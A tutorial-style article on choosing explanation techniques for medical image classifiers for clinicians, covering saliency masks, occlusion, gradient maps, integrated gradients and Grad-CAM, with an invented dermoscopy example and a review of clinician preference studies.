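# Choosing explanation techniques for expert users of medical image classifiers

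## What the families of explanation are and how they differ

A medical image classifier is a trained model that takes an image, such as a chest X-ray or a magnified photograph of a mole, and returns a probability for each diagnosis or grade. Most are deep neural networks, which give no grounds for the probabilities they return. An explanation technique gives some information about those grounds, in the form of a coloured overlay, a list of numbers, a rule, or another image to compare with. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) defines an explanation as an interface between people and a decision maker that is both an accurate proxy for the decision maker and understandable to people. Many techniques meet only one of these two conditions.

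Expert users are clinicians, such as radiologists, dermatologists and pathologists, who learned to read this kind of image without AI. Because of their training, they can notice when a classifier has relied on something medically irrelevant, but they are also tempted to accept an explanation because it matches what they would have said.

The techniques on offer fall roughly into seven families: saliency masks, sensitivity analysis, feature importance, Shapley values, decision rules, exemplars and counter-exemplars.

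### What a classifier outputs

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class. A function called softmax often rescales these numbers so that they sum to one across the diagnoses. Other networks compute a separate probability for each finding, and these need not sum to one. Gómez-Martínez, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *DermArtifactDB*, trained such a network to detect seven artefacts in skin images, among them hair, gel bubbles and ruler markings, and counted an artefact as present if its probability was at least 0.5. The difference matters for explanation because, under softmax, a region of the image can raise the probability of melanoma simply by lowering the score for a harmless mole.

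Clinicians often see a classifier's outputs only after further processing. The skin classifier in *Augmenting the accuracy of trainee doctors in diagnosing skin lesions* distinguishes 178 disease classes but reports three potential diagnoses and a malignancy score from 0 to 100. The score adds up the outputs for five tumour classes and a fifth of the outputs for actinic keratosis (a precancerous patch) and ulcers. Thresholds at 10 and 20 divide the score into low, medium and high risk. "Why high risk?" and "why melanoma?" are therefore questions about different quantities, and a team has to decide which output to explain before it picks a technique.

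The probability also doesn't show how reliable it is. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for practising radiologists, notes that a model may assign a high probability to a wrong prediction. Methods for estimating uncertainty address that problem, but they don't explain why the model made the prediction.

### Why the weights do not give the reasons

Anyone with the model file can print every weight in it. The weights are numbers, often many millions of them, and no single weight has a medical meaning such as "irregular border". The network multiplies pixel values by weights, adds up the results, passes them through a non-linear function and repeats this over many layers.

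The units in the middle of the network are only a little easier to interpret. *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability* (2026), which concerns language models for clinical neuroscience, describes a neuron as polysemantic when it encodes several concepts at once. One hypothesis, called superposition, is that networks represent more features than they have neurons by giving each feature its own direction, nearly at right angles to the others.

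Researchers have begun to separate these mixtures with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the internal activity of the first as a long list of features, only a few of which are active for any one image. *MedSAE* (Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to a model of chest radiographs and their reports, and the resulting features were easier to interpret than the raw ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026), ten such features recovered 87.8% of the full representation's performance on downstream tasks. These features make the model less opaque, but a list of them doesn't show which ones changed the predicted probability for a particular patient, which is usually what the clinician wants to know. Most techniques in the seven families address that question more directly by relating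 the contents of the image to the model's output.

### An invented lesion with three regions

A small fictional case makes the techniques easier to compare. A dermatologist photographs a pigmented lesion through a dermatoscope, a lighted magnifier for the skin. The image has three regions of interest:

- V, a blue-white veil (a hazy bluish film over part of the lesion);
- N, an irregular pigment network (a brown mesh with uneven lines);
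- R, a ruler mark beside the lesion.

The classifier labels an image as melanoma when the melanoma probability is above 0.5. The table shows that probability when only the listed regions are visible. All the numbers are invented.

| Visible regions | Melanoma probability | Label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | Not melanoma |
| V | 0.40 | Not melanoma |
| N | 0.30 | Not melanoma |
| R | 0.20 | Not melanoma |
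| V + N | 0.80 | Melanoma |
| V + R | 0.60 | Melanoma |
| N + R | 0.40 | Not melanoma |
| V + N + R | 0.90 | Melanoma |

V and N are named clinical features, signs that clinicians already have a word for. Dermatologists learn to look for such signs using checklists like the ABCD rule and the 7-point checklist, which *The Possibility of Deep Learning-Based, Computer-Aided Skin Tumor Classifiers* lists among the usual teaching methods. R, the ruler mark, is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is medically irrelevant to it. Each row with the ruler mark has a higher probability than the matching row without it.

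Ruler marks are common enough to make this realistic. Gómez-Martínez and colleagues found them in 20.3% of 19,000 images from ISIC-2019, a public collection used for training skin classifiers, and in none of the 200 images of PH2, which come from a single Portuguese hospital. To create a shortcut, the marks would also have to appear more often with one diagnosis than with another. There is more direct evidence for marks on the skin. *Reducing the Impact of Confounding Factors on Skin Cancer Classification* cites a dermatology study in which skin markings raised the melanoma scores that neural networks gave to harmless moles, which increased the number of false positives.

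The invented table is useful for checking explanations because it lists the answers for all eight combinations of its three regions. A real image divided into 50 regions has more than a quadrillion combinations, so a technique has to sample, approximate or take some other route.

### Local or global, post hoc or built-in, faithful or plausible

A local explanation explains one prediction, such as why this lesion got 0.90. A global explanation describes how the classifier works across cases, such as whether a ruler mark tends to raise the probability wherever it appears. The table above is local because it covers only one image, so it can't show how the classifier treats rulers in general. A clinician with a patient mostly needs local explanations, while a hospital deciding whether to adopt the tool needs global ones as well. Some techniques can provide both. SHAP, a widely used method for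 computing Shapley values, explains single predictions, and analysts can aggregate those explanations over a group of patients.

Post hoc explanations come from a separate procedure run on a finished classifier, while built-in explanations are part of the classifier's own computation. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) calls models with built-in explanations transparent or explainable by design. An example is a network that first scores named clinical features and then computes the diagnosis from those scores. Post hoc explanations dominate in radiology because many of the tools in use are black boxes. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* reports a dispute over whether such explanations are good enough. Critics argue that a post hoc explanation has limited clinical value, however intuitive it looks,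 if it cannot reliably reconstruct the model's reasoning. According to the review, there is a strong case for built-in explanations where a model that provides them performs about as well as a black box, and post hoc methods should be kept for auditing the black boxes that hospitals already have.

Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the classifier used, and plausibility is how well it agrees with what a clinician would expect. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, drew this distinction for language processing and noted that an explanation can have either property without the other. A mask over the invented lesion that shades V and N but leaves R, the ruler mark, blank would seem sensible to a dermatologist. It would be unfaithful, because the ruler mark raises the probability from 0.80 to 0.90. A mask that also shaded the ruler mark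 would look odd but be more useful.

Zech and colleagues applied activation maps, a type of saliency mask, to a chest X-ray model. The maps showed that the markers for the left and right side of the image were driving the predictions, as Wang, Karaman and colleagues (2024) report in *A Framework for Interpretability in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*.

The opposite failure, an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful, is harder to catch. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that it may be the worst case when much depends on the explanation, as when a judge trusts the explanation of a reoffending prediction. A radiologist looking at a heatmap over the right lesion faces a similar risk, because a misleading map and a faithful one can look identical. Engineers cannot check faithfulness by observing the decision directly, either. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied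 Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as an open validation problem in which researchers have to use indirect tests, and the conclusions can vary between tasks and models. The same doubt applies to models that read an image and write out their reasons in prose, since the text may rationalise an answer that the model reached in some other way.

### The seven families and their questions

One practical way to tell the families apart is by the question each can answer. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, sorted explanation methods in this way under headings such as "why", "why not", "what if" and "how to be that", the last meaning what would have to change for a different prediction. A similar sorting for the seven families, applied to the invented lesion, looks like this:

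| Family | Question | What the reader gets |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency mask | Where? | An overlay that shades V, N and R by their influence |
| Sensitivity analysis | What if this changed? | The new probability once someone covers the ruler mark |
| Feature importance | How much did each feature count? | One number each for V, N and R |
| Shapley value | How much, averaged over all orders of adding the features? | One number each, together making up the rise from 0.10 to 0.90 |
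| Decision rule | By what rule? | "If V and N are present, then melanoma" |
| Exemplar | Like which cases? | Other images that the classifier labels melanoma |
| Counter-exemplar | What would make it different? | A similar lesion without the veil, which the classifier labels not melanoma |

A saliency mask, also called a heatmap or saliency map, is the format radiologists meet most often. It shows only where in the image the classifier responded, not which feature it responded to. If the mask is brightest over a blue-white veil, the classifier may have responded to the veil or just to a bluish colour. Gómez-Martínez and colleagues list blue-white veil among the structures that people most often confuse with ink markings on the skin, so even the location can be interpreted in more than one way.

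Sensitivity analysis means changing the input in a controlled way and recording how the output changes. The change can be covering a region, shifting the brightness or rotating the image. The results apply only to the changes tested, so a classifier whose output is unaffected by brightness may still be affected by a ruler in the image.

Feature importance and decision rules both require features. In a table of patient data, these are the columns, such as age or a laboratory value. An image consists of pixels, so somebody first has to divide it into regions or score it for named clinical features. This is probably why Bodria and colleagues list rules and feature importance as explanation types for tabular data but not for images. Course slides from the University of Pisa for 2025/26 do the same. For images, both sources instead list "concept attribution", which measures how sensitive the output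 is to a concept the user supplies. In medicine, this concept can be a named clinical feature.

A rule can also be correct but incomplete. "If V and N are present, then melanoma" holds in every row of the table where it applies, but it doesn't cover the row a safety reviewer would most like to see, in which the veil and the ruler mark suffice without an irregular network.

Exemplars are images that the classifier puts in the same class as the case at hand, though a biopsy may have shown something else. They can be real cases from an archive or synthetic images. *Explainable Deep Image Classifiers for Skin Lesion Diagnosis* (2021) uses synthetic ones. Counter-exemplars resemble the case, but the classifier puts them in a different class. A counterfactual image is a counter-exemplar made by changing the case itself as little as possible. Guidotti and colleagues remarked in 2018 that such near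 misses can be more informative than the direct explanation, though hardly anyone looked at them at the time.

Liao and colleagues derived the question list from the literature on algorithms and tested it in interviews with 20 design practitioners at IBM, none of whom they recruited as clinicians. The list is a decent guide to the questions the techniques can answer, but a pathologist grading a biopsy may not ask them.

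### Where the families overlap

Some family names describe how a technique works and others describe what it displays, so one technique can belong to two families. To make an occlusion map, for example, the software covers each region of the image in turn, records how far the probability falls, and colours the region accordingly. The result is a saliency mask produced by sensitivity analysis. Similarly, Shapley values are one way of assigning feature importance, with a particular rule for dividing the credit when features work together, as the veil and the network do in the invented lesion.

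*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) found that 26 existing methods all simulate the removal of features and measure the effect on the model. The methods differ in how they remove a feature, which behaviour of the model they measure, and how they summarise the effect. Occlusion replaces one region at a time with zeros. LIME hides many combinations of regions behind a default value and fits a simple additive model to the results. SHAP averages over the values that the missing features might have taken and computes Shapley values. All three measure the model's prediction. Covert and colleagues built more than 60 further methods by mixing these choices.

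The method used to remove part of an image deserves some scrutiny. In the invented table, "not visible" could mean covered with a black patch, blurred, or painted over with healthy skin. If a classifier was never trained on images with black squares on skin, the square itself may affect its output, so the results in a real table of this kind could depend on the removal method.

Even specialists disagree about which family a method belongs to. Integrated gradients adds up the model's responses along a path from a blank or neutral image to the real one. Guidotti and colleagues put it under sensitivity analysis, while *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* describes it alongside saliency maps. Other tools produce several kinds of explanation at once. *Exemplars and Counterexemplars Explanations for Image Classifiers, Targeting Skin Lesion Labeling* (2023) applies one such tool,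 ABELE, to skin lesions. ABELE learns rules from artificial variants of the case, uses the rules to select exemplars and counter-exemplars, and extracts a saliency map from those.

The classification goes back to the 2018 survey by Guidotti and colleagues, who sorted methods by the problem they solve and the form of explanation they return. Their eight forms include five of the seven families: saliency masks, sensitivity analysis, feature importance, decision rules and exemplars (under the name prototype selection). The other three forms are decision trees, partial dependence plots (which chart the output against one or two inputs) and neuron activation. The list omits the remaining two families, Shapley values and counter-exemplars. Bodria and colleagues, from an overlapping group in Pisa, later added counterfactuals and put SHAP under feature importance. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence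 in Biomedical Image Analysis* (Dagnaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses three groups: methods that mark the image, methods that explain through examples, concepts or text, and methods that analyse the model's internal representations.

Research with clinicians has covered these families unevenly. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Attribution methods, which include saliency masks, occlusion and SHAP, appeared in 37 of the studies, example-based methods (including counterfactuals) in 11, concept-based methods in six and rule-based methods in one. Grad-CAM, which draws a coarse heatmap from a network's last convolutional layer, accounted for 20 of the 101 method uses counted in the review. A team that chooses a heatmap will therefore find much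 more earlier work with clinicians to compare against than one that chooses rules.

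## Establish what the expert reader needs to know

A dermatologist deciding on a biopsy and a hospital committee choosing software need different explanations, so a team should write down who will read the explanation, when, and why before picking a technique.

### What the explanation is for

Expert readers often need to check just one finding and have little time to do it. For *CheXplain*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2020) surveyed 39 referring physicians (doctors who send patients for imaging) and 38 radiologists about chest X-rays, then designed a prototype with three physicians. One of the three, a radiologist, said that physicians come to an X-ray with a specific question, such as whether a patient with chest pain has a collapsed lung or where a swallowed object is. Another suggested a separate mode for urgent cases. When six other people tried the finished prototype, one wanted to see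 the important findings sooner when in a hurry, while another still wanted to see everything.

Clinicians seem to want explanations most when they disagree with the AI. The referring physicians in the survey were more likely to need one when they thought the AI was wrong or weren't sure who was right. *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence*, a synthesis of interview research, reports the same pattern. For *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis*, Ketabi, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked 46 radiologists and trainees what they would do if a model contradicted them. Sixteen of the 20 residents and ten of the roughly 14 seniors (radiologists with more than ten years' experience) said they would study the model's explanation. Many seniors would also ask colleagues or check the literature, and only three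 respondents would not trust the model's diagnosis at all.

Baskerville, Willaime and colleagues (2026), in *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, studied ten specialist radiologists as they staged lung cancer by grading the tumour, the lymph nodes and any spread. Each radiologist staged a case alone, then saw an AI recommendation, then an explanation of it, and could revise the stage after each. The explanations changed the radiologists' confidence almost only where they had disagreed with the AI, and only one radiologist changed a stage after seeing an explanation. This is weak evidence because each radiologist read only three cases, but it suggests that experts may use explanations mainly to decide how much to doubt the AI.

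Expert readers may also want an explanation that helps them word a report. Ketabi and colleagues found that one common reason for wanting explanations was to express a degree of certainty in the radiological report. Of their 46 respondents, 44 explain their own diagnoses to colleagues by pointing to important imaging features. A heatmap provides no wording for the degree of certainty or the features.

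Approving a model for use requires global information, and much of it isn't explanation in the usual sense. *Clinicians' Voice* (Röber, Goedhart and Birbil, 2024) cites interviews in which pathologists wanted to know how conservative or liberal an AI tool was and what data it had been trained on. Among Ketabi and colleagues' respondents, 78% called for validation at outside sites and 74% for prospective validation. Bias in the training data worried 86% of the seniors and 45% of the residents, but only half of the seniors thought an explainable model would be better at revealing it, and the other half were unsure. The six radiologists interviewed for *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024) based their trust on extensive performance testing as well as on reasons for the predictions.

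### What the expert can already see

A dermatologist looking at the invented lesion can see the veil, the irregular network and the ruler mark, but she can't see which of them the classifier used. A general practitioner may not recognise the veil and would learn something from an arrow pointing to it, but the dermatologist would learn almost nothing from it.

*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) compared radiologists with emergency and internal medicine physicians. The 222 participants reviewed chest X-rays with correct diagnostic advice, sometimes with an annotation showing where the condition was visible. The non-radiologists rated the annotated advice 0.24 points higher on a seven-point scale, and their diagnoses improved. Radiologists rated it only 0.11 points higher and had a smaller gain in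 accuracy, and both effects could be due to chance. The paper's regression models don't test whether the annotations helped one group more than the other, so the contrast is only suggestive. On the hardest case, the annotations seemed to help radiologists as well. Experts do miss subtle findings, so annotations that point to them are still useful.

Experience may matter more when the AI is wrong. In *Translating the machine* (2025), Wysocki, Mak and colleagues interviewed 27 clinicians about AI readings of retinal scans. When the AI misread a complex case, the explanations rightly lowered experienced clinicians' trust, while less experienced clinicians gave mixed responses. Research on melanoma is less clear. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), clinicians with the most dermoscopy experience gained most from explanations, but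 the eye-tracking study *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024) found no correlation between experience and gain.

Xie and colleagues distinguish explanations, which describe how the AI reached its result, from justifications, which are outside evidence that supports the result, such as the patient's earlier scans. They recommend more explanation for people who analyse images, such as radiologists, and more justification for the referring physicians who act on the analysis.

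Mixing the two can mislead users. The CheXplain prototype displayed earlier X-rays beside the current one, and two of the six people who tried it thought the AI had analysed those as well, although the classifier takes only a single image. All six also said the AI reached its findings partly by comparing the image with prior ones. Xie and colleagues count this as a gain in understanding, but it looks more like the same mistake. An interface should clearly label anything it shows that the classifier didn't receive.

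### What clinicians say they want

The survey by Ketabi and colleagues is the most direct source on radiologists. Respondents chose which elements make a model explainable and could pick several.

| Element | Seniors | Residents |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions that focus on relevant imaging features | 86% | 70% |
| Visual heatmaps | 79% | 65% |
| Standard terminology and scoring systems | 86% | 0% |

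Counterfactual explanations came last, at 33%. Standard scoring systems include BI-RADS, the scale radiologists use to report breast imaging.

The percentages are less reliable than they look because the sample is small. With about 14 seniors, 86% is 12 people, and if two of them had answered differently, the gap with the residents on imaging features would have disappeared. The gap on scoring systems is much too large for two answers to erase, but it is odd, since residents have to learn these systems too. A team building for younger radiologists should ask them directly before leaving the scores out.

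Also, the top answer, "focusing on relevant features", describes what respondents want the classifier to do, not a format for explanations. An explanation can only reveal whether the classifier does it. A developer who takes the answer as a design instruction might produce overlays that are plausible but unfaithful to the classifier.

Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, got a very different result for heatmaps. Their 33 participants rated eight ways of explaining a chest X-ray diagnosis, as well as a diagnosis with no explanation, on a scale from 1 to 5. A bounding box (a rectangle around the diseased area) with a written report came first on every measure.

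| Format | Understandable | Complete | Speeds up diagnosis | Usable in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box and report | 4.18 | 3.91 | 3.82 | 3.88 |
| Report alone | 3.70 | 3.24 | 3.06 | 3.36 |
| Box alone | 3.67 | 2.91 | 3.36 | 3.55 |
| Heatmap alone | 2.73 | 2.03 | 2.06 | 2.42 |
| No explanation | 3.24 | 1.85 | 2.64 | 2.64 |

On three of the four measures, participants rated the heatmap lower than no explanation. But only 12% of them, about four people, worked in radiology, and 15% were medical students. A box and a report give non-experts what they lack, the location and name of the disease, but don't show what the classifier used to make its prediction. Wagner and Schlippe made the combined example by adding a report to an image from a public dataset, so the ratings measure presentation and provide little evidence about any classifier's reasoning.

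The PET-CT specialists in Baskerville and colleagues' study preferred a heatmap to a plot of patterns the AI had learned and a decision tree of its staging logic. Of the nine who gave a usable ranking, six put the heatmap first, mainly because it was easy to use and tied directly to the scan. The heatmaps were mock-ups that a consultant radiologist had derived from real reports, so they were probably cleaner than software would produce. Their quality matters because in *Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) techniques in chest radiology imaging*, most participants preferred Grad-CAM to LIME only on condition that the heatmaps became more accurate and came with more detail.

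Many of the specialists felt that the deeper explanations weren't worth the effort, at least in straightforward cases. They asked to be able to adjust the depth to the difficulty of the case.

Röber and colleagues interviewed 11 clinicians in the Netherlands, from fields including radiology, surgery and general practice, about an example with tabular data. Most preferred feature importance scores because they could take them in at a glance. Some distrusted the scores for the same reason, and one found such a simple account of a complex decision almost "not believable". Rules seemed close to how clinicians decide, but two interviewees thought a long list would be too complicated to use on the spot. One objected that a counterfactual draws attention to some other patient. About half brought up the model's background, such as its training data and validation, and interviewees also wanted to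 see how certain a prediction was.

Even experts within one specialty may prefer different types of explanation. When asked which type they preferred, the five experienced endoscopists in *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection* gave five different answers. One wanted no explanations but thought two of the formats would be useful for developing the model.

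### How far to trust a stated preference

Nearly all of this evidence comes from small groups. In the 51 studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed, the median number of clinicians was ten. Only 18 of the studies explicitly asked clinicians to compare or rank methods. The volunteers also may not be typical. Röber and colleagues note that people interested in the subject are more likely to agree to an interview, and four of Baskerville and colleagues' ten radiologists had done AI research.

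Respondents may also be judging explanations they have never used. Just over half of those in the radiologist survey had no significant experience with machine learning, and they answered a questionnaire without reading cases in each format. A counterfactual image is hard to picture from a phrase on a form, so its last place may partly reflect unfamiliarity. Röber and colleagues' interviewees said they might favour feature importance scores because they already knew them. Ud Din and colleagues describe an experiment in which counterfactual images scored higher than LIME and another attribution method on trust and satisfaction. The 118 participants were non-experts, so the result doesn't settle what radiologists would think after using them.

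More seriously, the explanations users like are not always the ones that help them. The least popular format in the PET-CT study, the plot of learned patterns, showed that the AI was relying on an oversimplified criterion, distance from the primary tumour. Participants often blamed the explanation for this error in the AI's logic. A team that selected formats by popularity would have discarded the plot that revealed it. Ud Din and colleagues also report that the ophthalmology clinicians interviewed by Wysocki and colleagues often thought they understood the AI outputs better than they did. About half of Wagner and Schlippe's participants trusted false AI diagnoses across the formats tested.

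Stated requirements can also be less strict than they sound. Of Ketabi and colleagues' 46 respondents, 42 called explainability a prerequisite for trust, yet most said that a model without it could enter their workflow if it consistently performed about as well as radiologists.

What clinicians say is still good evidence of how long they have, what words they use and which decision they face, so a team doesn't need an experiment to learn these. Their stated preferences are much weaker evidence of which technique will help. A team can improve its interviews by showing clinicians real output on familiar cases, including one where the classifier is wrong, and asking what they would do next.

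### A requirements sheet for the invented lesion

Suppose the dermatologist is inclined to photograph the lesion again in three months, and the classifier labels it melanoma. A completed sheet might look like this (the details are invented):

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reader | Dermatologist who reads dermatoscope images daily and has little experience with machine learning |
| Moment | During the appointment, after she has recorded her own opinion |
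| Decision | Biopsy now, or a new photograph in three months |
| Purpose | To settle a disagreement with the classifier |
| What she can already see | The veil, the irregular network and the ruler mark |
| Her question | How much did each of the three count, and would the label change without the ruler mark? |
| Output to explain | The melanoma probability of 0.90, against the threshold of 0.5 |
| Vocabulary | The names of signs on dermatologists' checklists |
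| Time | Thirty seconds, with more detail on request |
| Also on screen | The uncertainty of the prediction, the classifier's test results on similar patients, and a note of what the classifier received as input |
| Acceptance test | From the explanation alone, she can tell that the ruler mark raised the probability but that the label would be melanoma without it |

The acceptance test has a known answer because the invented table gives a probability of 0.80 for the veil and network without the ruler mark. For a real image, the team would have to find the answer by experiment. The sheet already rules out some designs, such as an outline around the whole lesion, which would only show the dermatologist a location she already knows. The hospital committee would need a separate sheet, with a question about ruler marks across many patients and no thirty-second limit.

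## Produce saliency masks and run sensitivity analysis

The most direct way to answer the dermatologist's question on the requirements sheet is to cover the veil, the pigment network and the ruler mark in turn and rerun the classifier each time. Other techniques use the classifier's gradients, which is usually faster but harder to interpret. Both approaches usually produce a coloured overlay.

### Occlusion

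*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) covered portions of an image to find out which parts of the scene mattered for its classification. If F(x) is the probability for the full image, the influence of a region r is the drop in probability once a patch covers it:

$$\Delta_r = F(x) - F(x_{\text{without } r})$$

A negative drop means that the probability rose when the patch covered the region, so the region had counted against the diagnosis.

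The invented lesion has a melanoma probability of 0.90 with everything visible. Covering its regions gives these results:

| Covered | Still visible | Probability | Drop | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V (veil) | N + R | 0.40 | 0.50 | Not melanoma |
| N (network) | V + R | 0.60 | 0.30 | Melanoma |
| R (ruler mark) | V + N | 0.80 | 0.10 | Melanoma |
| V + N | R | 0.20 | 0.70 | Not melanoma |
| V + R | N | 0.30 | 0.60 | Not melanoma |
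| N + R | V | 0.40 | 0.50 | Not melanoma |

The answer to the dermatologist's question about the ruler mark is in the third row. An interface that prints the numbers passes the acceptance test on her sheet, but one that only shows a faint tint over the ruler mark would not.

The drops for the three single regions add up to 0.90, although the full image is only 0.80 above the empty one. The discrepancy arises because the veil and the network interact. Covering both lowers the probability by 0.70, while their separate drops add up to 0.80. The classifier adds an extra 0.10 when both are present, and covering either one removes it, so occlusion counts it twice. The drops are therefore not shares of the prediction, and an interface shouldn't show them as percentages. (Shapley values do divide the total exactly.)

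Interactions between features can also hide a feature's influence. If the photograph contained two ruler marks and the classifier needed only one, covering either one alone would not change the prediction, so both would seem to have no influence.

The small drop for the ruler mark somewhat understates the model's reliance on it, because the mark decides the label when the network is covered. A team can detect this by covering regions in pairs, but not by covering them one at a time. Three regions have only three pairs, but 50 have 1,225, so a team would normally test pairs only for regions it already suspects.

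On a real image, the user has to choose the patch's size, how far it moves each time, and what fills it. A patch much smaller than the veil may leave enough of it visible for the classifier to respond as before. A patch that covers both the veil and the network gives a single drop of 0.70, which can't be assigned to either. On an image 320 pixels square, a 40-pixel patch needs 64 runs if it moves 40 pixels at a time and 841 if it moves 10. For the filling, *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017) describes grey squares and black superpixels (irregular patches that follow the image's boundaries). A team should try at least two fillings, because the classifier may respond to the patch itself.

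The same procedure works for changes that aren't tied to one part of the image. If the team brightened the photograph by 10% and the probability fell from 0.90 to 0.45, the dermatologist would learn that the label depends on the lighting, which a mask could not show her.

### Gradient maps

A gradient map replaces the patch with a tiny change to each pixel. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced it as an "image-specific class saliency map". Near the image I₀, a straight-line approximation describes the score S for class c:

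$$S_c(I) \approx w^T I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

Each entry of w is the rate at which the score changes as one pixel value changes. One backward pass, the operation also used to train the network, computes all the entries, so a gradient map takes far less time than hundreds of occlusion runs. To draw the mask, software usually takes the absolute value of each entry and combines the colour channels. The user chooses which class to explain and whether to use its score before softmax or its probability after it.

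Taking absolute values discards the sign, so saliency maps don't distinguish a pixel that supports a class from one that contradicts it. *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Techniques* lists this among their limits.

A more basic problem is that a gradient measures the effect of small changes, while clinicians usually want to know how the presence or absence of a sign affects the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function of one input that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2, on the flat part, the gradient is zero, although the input is the only reason the output is 1. Similarly, a classifier might give a lesion the same score whether its veil is deep blue or slightly paler. The gradient over the veil would then be close to zero even if removing the veil would change the diagnosis.

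Several variants are meant to produce cleaner maps. SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of the image, and guided backpropagation blocks negative signals on the backward pass. Neither is designed to address flat regions.

### Integrated gradients and the choice of baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues' own solution, integrated gradients, starts from a reference image x′, called the baseline, and fades in the real image x step by step. At each step the software computes the gradient for every pixel. It then averages these gradients and multiplies the average by the difference between the pixel's real and baseline values:

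$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here α runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the real image). Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps bring the sum within 5% of the integral. The contributions of all pixels should add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness, so a user can compare the computed total with this difference and add steps if the two don't match. For the invented lesion, with the empty image as baseline, the pixel contributions would add up to 0.80, whereas occlusion gives 0.90. How they would divide among the three regions depends on the classifier's outputs for partly faded images, which the invented table doesn't include.

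Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its type that treats interchangeable inputs equally. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that other researchers have found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they offer four sets of axioms that each uniquely identify the method. For a medical team, the choice of baseline is more pressing, because the mathematics assumes that a baseline has already been chosen.

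The 2017 paper recommended a baseline with a score near zero and no signal, such as a black image. But black often carries information in medical images. On an X-ray, for example, it can mean air. Wherever a pixel is as dark as the baseline, the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is zero, so the pixel gets no credit however the classifier used it. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (Geiger, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of manometry, a recording of pressure in the gullet, where disease can appear as the absence of a normal pressure wave and so match a black baseline. Blurred or random-noise baselines are unlike anything in the training data, so the classifier's gradients there may be unreliable.

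They propose instead that a baseline should have a score near zero for the disease, be a plausible medical image, and stay close to the patient's own image. Such a baseline is in effect a healthy version of the same scan. They generated these baselines with a diffusion model and a variational autoencoder, and compared the resulting masks with expert outlines of the disease. The table gives the share of each mask's total intensity that fell outside the outline, so lower is better.

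| Baseline | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 85% | 92% | 65% |
| Blurred | 89% | 87% | 81% |
| Random noise | 92% | 94% | 82% |
| Healthy version (diffusion) | 75% | 85% | 60% |
| Healthy version (autoencoder) | 72% | 88% | 61% |

Healthy baselines did best overall, though the blurred image was about as good on chest X-rays. Subtracting the healthy version from the real scan, without integrated gradients, did much worse on chest X-rays, with 97% of the mask's intensity falling outside the outline. Even the best masks had most of their intensity outside the outline.

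The improvement is also weaker evidence about the classifier than it seems. A healthy baseline differs from the real image mainly where the disease is, and the formula gives zero to every pixel that doesn't differ. The mask therefore has to move towards the disease, whatever features the classifier used. Suppose a generator removed the veil and the irregular network from the invented lesion but kept the ruler mark. The baseline would have a probability of 0.20, the pixels of the veil and the network would share the remaining 0.70, and the ruler mark would get zero. The mask would correctly explain why the lesion differs from its healthy version, but it would hide the shortcut. To find shortcuts, a team needs a second baseline that also leaves out the ruler mark.

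### Grad-CAM and the choice of layer

Grad-CAM, the technique most often tested with clinicians, works on the feature maps that a convolutional network produces from an image, rather than directly on pixels. These maps are coarse grids that record where the network detected each of its learned patterns. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) combines them as follows.

1. Compute the gradient of the class score yᶜ, before softmax, with respect to every cell of every feature map Aᵏ.
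2. Average the gradients over the Z cells of each map, which gives one weight per map:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

3. Multiply each map by its weight, add the results, and set negative values to zero (the function ReLU):

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

4. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image by interpolation and lay it over the image in colour.

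Suppose one feature map has a value of 3 over the veil and a weight of 0.4, while another has a value of 2 over some evenly coloured skin and a weight of −0.3. Both are zero elsewhere. The weighted sum is 1.2 over the veil and −0.6 over the skin. ReLU changes −0.6 to zero, so the skin stays blank even though it lowered the melanoma score.

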